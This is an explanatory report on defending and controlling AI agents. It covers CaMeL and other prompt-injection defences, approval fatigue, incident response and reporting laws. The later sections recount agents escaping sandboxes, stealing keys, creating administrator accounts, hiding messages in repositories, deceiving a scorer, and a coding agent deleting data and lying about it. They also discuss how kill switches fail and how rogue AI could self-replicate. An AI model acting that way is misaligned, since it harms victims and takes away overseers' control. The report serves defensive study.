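Debenedetti and colleagues reported in the revised version of their paper that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office jobs, compared with 84% for an agent without it. Nikolaou and colleagues later found a larger drop. They ran 97 of the tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and CaMeL completed 49. In 17 of the failures, the security rules blocked a harmless task in both CaMeL and the researchers' extended version of it. In another 22, both versions ran a plan that didn't do what the user wanted. A better model might avoid the bad plans, but the blocked tasks would need different rules.

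In *AutoDojo* (2026), the share of harmless tasks that CaMeL completed varied by more than 25 percentage points depending on the model.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested defences against newly generated attacks. The attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% of the time with CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks. Another defence let 7.5% of the attacks succeed but completed 90% of the tasks. These percentages would fit a test with 40 cases, in which CaMeL would have stopped only two more attacks than the other defence.

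On those figures, most companies would choose the rival. The case for CaMeL is that it relies on rules and labels, which stay the same however an attacker words an email. Defences that try to recognise hostile text may do worse once attackers have practised against them. The older AgentDojo attacks in the same study don't show whether this happens, because none of them succeeded against the recent model used, even without a defence.

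Completion scores measured during an attack can also be misleading. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information the task requires, such as the bill an agent is supposed to pay. No agent could complete such a task, whatever defence it used, so these scores overstate how much every defence reduces task completion.

### Later versions of CaMeL

CaMeL checks each action separately, so it can't easily enforce a rule about the whole plan, such as "never cut off a computer without approval" or "close every ticket you open". Nikolaou and colleagues added a step that checks the plan before the agent uses any tool. If some path through the plan would break a rule, the system shows that path to the privileged model and prompts it for a better plan. In a test based on a company's security desk, the system caught all seven unsafe plans that the researchers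 had written, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The test favored the new system because the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express.

Another of their tests is more relevant to agents that overstep without an attacker. The user said that time was short and told the agent to cut off a computer without getting the approval. The model planned to do so, but the check rejected the plan. The company's rule overrode an instruction from a trusted user, which CaMeL had allowed through when it ran without the check.

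*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several agents and restricts what they can send one another. It also describes a practical drawback of CaMeL. The privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of that output, so someone must first document the exact format of each tool's results. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model writes the whole plan in advance, with branches for different things the screen might show. A hostile page can't add steps but might influence which planned branch the agent takes, so the system also checks the quarantined model's description of the screen and stops if it detects an attack. Fixed plans probably suit routine jobs, such as paying a bill, better than research in which each finding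 determines the next question.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Operators can apply a simpler rule without rebuilding their agents. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should run only with supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its third property also covers harm such as deleting files.

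An agent that reads email, searches company files and sends messages has all three properties. Its operator could remove any one of them:

- **Untrusted input.** The agent reads only mail from colleagues. It can no longer help with customers or suppliers, and a colleague may still forward a hostile message.
- **Private data.** The agent reads and answers outside mail but can't search company files. It can handle general enquiries, though not questions about a particular contract. The operator also has to consider the mailbox itself, which probably contains private messages.
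- **Outside action.** The agent reads mail, searches files and writes drafts, but a person sends them. This keeps most of the agent's usefulness, provided that the person reads the drafts.

The operator could also split the work between sessions, but a saved note can carry untrusted input from one session into another, as in the auditor example. The operator therefore has to treat saved notes as untrusted unless they know the source.

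The rule targets prompt injection and does much less to stop agents that overstep without an attacker. Replit's agent worked only from its user's instructions and could change a live database. It had two of the three properties, so the rule would have allowed it, but it still deleted the data. Meta argued for the rule with examples rather than measurements, so its effect on the number of successful attacks is unknown.

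### How well people review requests

Human approval is most useful for actions that are rare, serious and hard to undo. If deleting live data on Replit had required a separate confirmation from Lemkin, the agent could not have done it alone.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends requiring approval before an agent deletes critical records, resets a system or opens an external connection. It also says that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether it needs approval.

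Approval works less well when requests are frequent. If an agent makes 100 requests a day and each takes half a minute to check, checking takes the reviewer 50 minutes a day. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the reviewer will see one about every 100 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. This suggests that many approvals are routine, but it doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests may have been fine. To measure how carefully users review requests, researchers would have to mix harmful requests with ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones users approve.

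Some evidence comes from related work. Human reviewers at Anthropic dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, and OpenAI's on-call staff let an evaluation continue after learning that its agents were moving through the company's network. Both groups were judging alarms rather than requests, but they also had to decide whether something unusual was serious enough to stop.

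OWASP treats overloaded reviewers as a security threat, since an attacker could flood them with requests. It recommends approving low-risk actions automatically, limiting the number of requests and dividing the work among reviewers. It also suggests giving reviewers short AI-written explanations. These would save time but could be wrong or deceptive, like the reports from Replit's agent, so a reviewer should also see the exact recipient, file or amount, taken directly from the agent's pending action.

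A careful reviewer may still lack the authority to approve an action. Andrew, for example, had no authority to approve his agent's removal of a stranger from a gym's waiting list. Only the gym's software could have reliably prevented that, by checking whose place the agent was cancelling.

### Comparing the official advice

OWASP's newest project concerns how to enforce its long list of mitigations. In September, OWASP (2026) announced the donation of the Agent Control Standard to OWASP. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes it as a common way for agent software to apply an operator's rules while an agent is running. According to the Agent Control Standard project's launch announcement in May, a check can run when an agent receives input, calls a tool, saves a memory or starts another agent. The rule then allows, refuses or changes the action.

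Checking memories before the agent saves them is especially promising, because one false note can cause harm in many later sessions. But the standard only provides a place for the rules, and operators have to write them. *Agent Control Standard*, a copy of the project's code page that may be out of date, describes the first version as a public preview and lists a working agent that can refuse or change actions as planned for a later version. At launch, the project was still working on agent identity and short-lived credentials. Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials, which also covers what happens when a check itself fails.

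OWASP, the Australian Signals Directorate and the Gradient Institute all recommend giving agents less access, separating them from one another and not relying on a single safeguard. The Australian Signals Directorate is the most cautious, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. This would rule out an office agent with access to the payroll, however well its operator had secured it.

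Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents communicate by filling in fixed fields instead of writing free text. In their example, a travel agent that receives a form with no departure airport has to ask for one, while an agent that receives an ordinary message guesses and books the wrong flight. A fixed field for an amount or a date also leaves an attacker less room to insert instructions, though the field can still contain a false value.

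Reid and colleagues also stress that a company can impose such rules only on its own agents. In a marketplace shared with other companies, the participants have to agree on the rules. On the open internet, no central authority can enforce them.

The sources are most clearly in tension over having agents approve one another's actions. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well when the stakes are high. OWASP also recommends agreement among several agents before risky operations. But Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. They suggest using different models and having each agent answer before it sees the others' answers. Without these precautions, a second agent's approval may add little.

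| Recommendation | Main sources | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identities and expiring credentials | OWASP, Australian Signals Directorate | OpenAI's shared credentials illustrate the problem, but don't measure how well the remedy works |
| Fewer tools and less data | All three | Restricting one tool stopped every attack through another agent in a test of three models |
| Sandboxes and network limits | OWASP, Australian Signals Directorate | OpenAI's failed in July 2026; its new design has no published results |
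| Plans fixed in code | Reid and colleagues | CaMeL reduced successful attacks but blocked or failed many harmless tasks |
| Structured handoffs | Reid and colleagues | One study traced about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to poor coordination, but these were mostly accidents, not attacks |
| Human approval | OWASP, Australian Signals Directorate | Approval rates are known, but not how often people catch harmful requests |
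| Approval by other agents | OWASP, Australian Signals Directorate | A reviewing agent recovered most of the loss in one test, but similar models often share mistakes |

Three days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice on minimum permissions, isolation and human approval. The intrusion only partly supports this advice, because OpenAI already had sandboxes and network limits. In earlier guidance, the agency and its partners acknowledged that gaps in current testing methods make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate agents' security. Their advice to keep agents away from sensitive work is therefore easier to defend than any claim that a particular set of controls would make such work safe.

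## Stopping a rogue agent and repairing the damage

When preventive controls fail, the operator has to stop the agent and undo as much of the harm as possible. Suppose the office agent still has the false note about an auditor in its memory and has been sending salary lists to an attacker for three weeks. Ending the program would stop the emails, but it would not recover the lists or cancel any passwords the attacker found in them, and the note would take effect again when somebody restarted the agent.

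### The order of the response

Some steps destroy evidence that later ones need, so the order matters. A sensible order for the office agent would be:

1. Pause the agent, along with any scheduled tasks and helper agents it has started. Pausing keeps its working memory, which deletion would destroy.
2. Revoke its credentials, including any it could read as well as those its operator gave it.
3. Isolate the agents and services it touched. The finance agent may already have acted on its messages.
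4. Preserve its memory, messages and tool calls, and the logs of the services it used.
5. Remove the accounts, files and forwarding rules it left behind.
6. Restore its memory and software from clean copies.
7. Test it before giving back its access, using the email that caused the trouble among other things.

Operators should take the first three steps without waiting for a diagnosis, because an agent that keeps running can do more damage. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) quotes engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, who warns that an agent may take further actions based on its first mistake.

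Choosing a clean copy is difficult because the hostile content may have arrived before the agent did any visible harm. The agent saved the false note on a Monday and first leaked data on the Thursday, so Wednesday's backup predates the leak but already contains the note. The operator has to find out when the hostile content arrived, which is one reason to preserve the records before cleaning anything up.

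### What can outlast the agent

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 left behind several things that could do harm without them. On 13 July they stole the key that Artifactory, OpenAI's package store, used to sign administrator credentials. Six days later, other agents used key material left in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read to make themselves administrators again. To prevent this, OpenAI would have had to replace the key, because the agents could produce new credentials even if every existing one were revoked.

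The agents had also installed a small program on Hugging Face's servers that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. Stopping the agents at OpenAI would have left that program running. The agents had also connected an outside computer to Hugging Face's private network, so Hugging Face had to clean up its own systems whatever OpenAI did.

Restoring software can reinstall code that a rogue agent planted. According to OpenAI, agents put their own software into Artifactory, a package store, under the name of a trusted package. The company found no evidence that any other work had used it, but a team rebuilding a machine from that store might have installed it. Clean copies therefore need to come from somewhere the agent could not write to.

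### Why the stop control must be out of reach

A message telling an agent to stop works only if the agent obeys it. A stop function inside the agent's own program is little better if the agent can edit the program. A reliable control runs elsewhere, under credentials the agent can't read, and cuts off something the agent needs, such as its computing power, network connection or access to other services.

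Operators can easily store the keys to their stop control where a rogue agent could take them, and not notice the mistake. OpenAI kept credentials for its security monitoring tool in the same store as the other secrets its agents took on 19 July. If a company stores its stop control's keys that way, one break-in could expose them along with its other secrets.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a commercial control from Salesforce's MuleSoft. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true of credentials the product manages, but OpenAI's agents also used credentials they had found on the public internet, which their operator could not have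 blocked.

Stopping only the rogue agent does little harm to other work, but the operator has to know which agent it is. Blocking a credential that many agents share stops them all. A large system runs on many computers, so, as Axios points out, an operator can't shut it down by unplugging one machine.

### OpenAI's two clean-ups

OpenAI carried out two repairs in July, the first after agents overloaded Artifactory and the second after an alert on 19 July.

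| Step | 5–7 July | From 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Took Artifactory offline | Stopped the ExploitGym runs and blocked new ones |
| Revoke access | Revoked the agents' credentials and removed the shared one from new work | Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |
| Isolate | Blocked known flaws and restricted requests to Artifactory | At first blocked all outgoing connections from the affected research environment, and later removed Artifactory from it |
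| Preserve records | Kept Artifactory's stored data | Saved the files agents had left on an outside service, then removed them |
| Remove what agents left | Replaced the compromised copy of Artifactory | Disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and ended six programs they had started |
| Restore | Brought a rebuilt copy online | Reinstalled compromised machines and began rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage |
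| Restart | Resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July | Approved work case by case, with ExploitGym still disabled |

The first repair included most of the right steps, but agents reached the internet again less than two days after the rebuilt Artifactory went online. The repair had closed the known routes without changing the impossible tasks that led agents to look for a way out, or the model that had learned to look for one.

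The second repair was to take the models out of use. By 23 July, OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work that used the family of research models involved and locked away their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. It then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. Even the models' maker needed more than a week to find every version in use, so an ordinary company could easily overlook a forgotten agent.

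These figures come from OpenAI. The company hired outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its key findings, but the independent investigation by METR and Redwood researchers did not cover the clean-up.

### Thirty minutes to dismiss an alarm

OpenAI also now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. Its monitoring system should notify them within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. The company is working on a system to end evaluations when nobody answers a page.

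The events of 19 July suggest how much difference this could make. A security tool raised an alert at 12:03, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. By then, agents had taken the secrets from the company store (14:43), gained full control of one of the machines that Artifactory ran on (15:59) and created an administrator account (16:48). A pause at 12:33 would have come more than two hours before the first of these. However, responders had not yet connected the alert to ExploitGym, so they might not have known what to pause. OpenAI is developing tools to halt work by type of task, agent or evaluation, which would let responders stop work more broadly while they investigate.

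The rule also seems to address the mistake of 27 June, when staff knew the activity was real but let the evaluation continue. Whether it would have applied depends on how serious the alert was, and OpenAI is still working out how to classify alerts.

Pausing a harmless agent has a cost, C, and letting a rogue agent continue causes some harm, H. If the probability that an alert is real is p, pausing is worthwhile when

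p × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose the delay would allow $1 million of harm and an unnecessary pause costs $10,000. Pausing is then worthwhile if the alert has more than about a 1% chance of being real. Pausing a test run costs little, so OpenAI can use a cautious rule. A company whose agent handles customers' payments would lose more from a false alarm, and stopping the agent halfway through a job might cause errors.

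Axios reports that OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would remove the delay of waiting for a person to act, but an attacker who learned what triggers them could shut down a company's agents at will.

### How a victim can find the operator

A victim of a rogue agent usually sees only accounts, network addresses and actions. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that the agents were its own, according to The Decoder.

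Besides the stolen credentials and the name of OpenAI's server, a third clue connected the two companies' investigations on 20 July, when both had come across the same account on an outside storage service. An attacker could have planted any one of these clues to blame somebody else, but it's hard to see how all three could have matched by accident.

Other victims can investigate in a similar way. They can ask the companies that host the accounts and servers in their logs who was using them, and ask AI companies to search their records for the same names and times, but this only works if the companies are willing to help.

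An agent identifier would shorten the search. Each request from an agent would carry a code that leads to the agent's operator or to a company able to contact the operator. A cryptographic signature would make the code hard for others to forge. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still need to fill.

Identifiers would work best when the operator doesn't mind being found. The moderator of DseWiki, the German wiki that OpenAI's agents filled with messages, deleted posts for weeks without knowing whom to complain to, which an identifier would have shown immediately. It would have helped Hugging Face less, because the agents acted through stolen credentials and another company's software, and the identifier might not have been passed along. A malicious operator would leave it off. Websites could refuse agents without identifiers,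 but they would first have to distinguish agents from people.

Activity records would help with the cases that identifiers miss. If operators kept a searchable log of what each agent did, a victim could ask whether any agent had contacted a particular server at a particular time. Hugging Face, for example, could have asked about 16:07 on 11 July, when OpenAI's agents first ran their own commands there. The log would have to be stored where the agents couldn't alter it. It would also contain a lot of private information about users, so an operator would probably answer such questions without handing over the log.

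Shared incident reports could warn others before they become victims. In August 2026, Meta said its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a test, and researchers found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had escaped its sandbox to look up answers. If such reports used a common format to list the accounts and servers involved, companies could check their own logs for them.

METR wants AI companies to log all such incidents and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder. They might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR accepts that this could take months and suggests shorter first investigations to establish the basic facts.

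Attribution could affect governments' decisions about retaliation. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue agents. Knowing who was behind the attack emerged as a key need.

### What the reporting laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". The RAISE Act defines a frontier developer as one that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that only uses such a model, or makes small adjustments to one, is not a frontier developer.

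The New York law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. Such a risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
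- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to produce this behaviour don't count.

California's list is essentially the same, because New York amended its law to bring it closer to SB 53. But a developer has 72 hours to report in New York and 15 days in California, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is imminent danger.

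Neither law would require an ordinary company to report its rogue agent. The model's developer might have to, but only in extreme cases.

| Event | Must the company using the agent report it? | Must the model's developer report it? |
|---|---|---|
| An office agent leaks the payroll | No | No, because nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion |
| A coding agent deletes a customer's database and lies about it | No | No, because it deceived the customer, not the developer |
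| An agent at a hospital escapes control and causes a death | No | Probably, if it runs on a frontier model and the developer learns of it |

In the hospital case, neither law requires the hospital to tell the developer. The hospital could report the death directly to either state, because both accept reports from the public. But New York's office is required to review developers' reports and can choose whether to review others.

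The laws probably would not cover even the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI is a frontier developer, but nobody was hurt, and there is no public evidence of damage approaching $1 billion. The agents mostly tried to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people, though regulators might still read the deception category to include that.

A report would not necessarily have helped Hugging Face either. New York's deadline starts when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so it would not have started while OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents. Both states also exempt these reports from public-records requests. New York will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2028.

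This narrow scope is deliberate. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and aimed at the developers of the most powerful models. Other laws may fill part of the gap. For example, data-protection rules may require a company to notify its staff if its agent leaks their bank details, and the RAISE Act leaves such duties in place.

### Agents beyond their operator's control

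An operator can pause an agent only while someone cooperative controls the computers it runs on. In a scenario called rogue replication, agents learn to copy themselves, obtain computing power and avoid shutdown, and nobody has authority over all the computers they run on. Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation might believe it had retired its agents while copies kept running as a "shadow population" whose actions others could still trace to the organisation. They consider this to be at the limit of what companies using agents can manage.

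In 2024, METR published an analysis by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of the threat that an AI could use the internet to spread across the world's computers and coordinate its copies. This threat is one of the scenarios behind later work on emergency responses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that shutting down servers then stops being effective, and the copies best at avoiding detection survive. If the number of copies doubled every week, defenders would have to remove more than half of them each week to reduce the population, and the remaining copies would be increasingly hard to find.

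In a test, an open-weight model copied itself across computers on three continents, but *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that a leading model would also have to steal or recreate its own weights and might need specialised hardware. OpenAI's agents had not stolen or recreated their weights. They ran on the company's own computers, so OpenAI could stop them by ending their runs.

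Governments are poorly prepared for agents that can't be stopped this way. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends holding regular exercises and preparing containment measures in advance, though those measures may fail if an AI gains substantial resources before anyone detects it.

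In another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three options the United States could carry out quickly and alone against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. Vermeer doubts all three.

The most destructive is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, producing electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Each detonation would produce a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

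0.1 × 150,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations

Even electromagnetic pulses from nuclear detonations might not stop a rogue AI. A metal-clad building without windows reduces a pulse's field tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection. The pulses could also cripple the power and communications that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

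Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but it would still disrupt finance, public safety and other essential services. Vermeer examines three ways to do it:

- The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that data takes. The US government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- The 12 organisations that run the internet's central directory of names could switch it off. Nine are based in the United States, so this is more practical. But stored copies would keep many websites reachable for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses, which don't need the directory.
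- People could physically disconnect the places where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest, along with important undersea cables, would probably disrupt most traffic, but private and satellite links would remain.

At best, all three would contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each computer and organise this without the internet.

The third option is to release other AI programs. Some would spread and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, while others would find and delete it. Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work than the other options, but they don't exist yet. A program independent enough to defeat a rogue AI might itself escape control, and strict limits to prevent that might cause it to lose. The defenders' main advantage would be access to whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to seize computing power one machine at a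 time.

The paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and options that would require long negotiations with other countries. Its pessimistic conclusions therefore apply only to unilateral action on a global scale. Vermeer expects local measures would probably be better than nuclear pulses where defenders can identify specific targets. He also thinks countries could act together quickly if they had planned before the crisis.

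One plan would build the stop control into hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence, so that withdrawing the licence would cut off an AI's computing power. According to Axios, versions of the technology exist but would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to build the controls into all such chips, and chips already in use without them would keep running.
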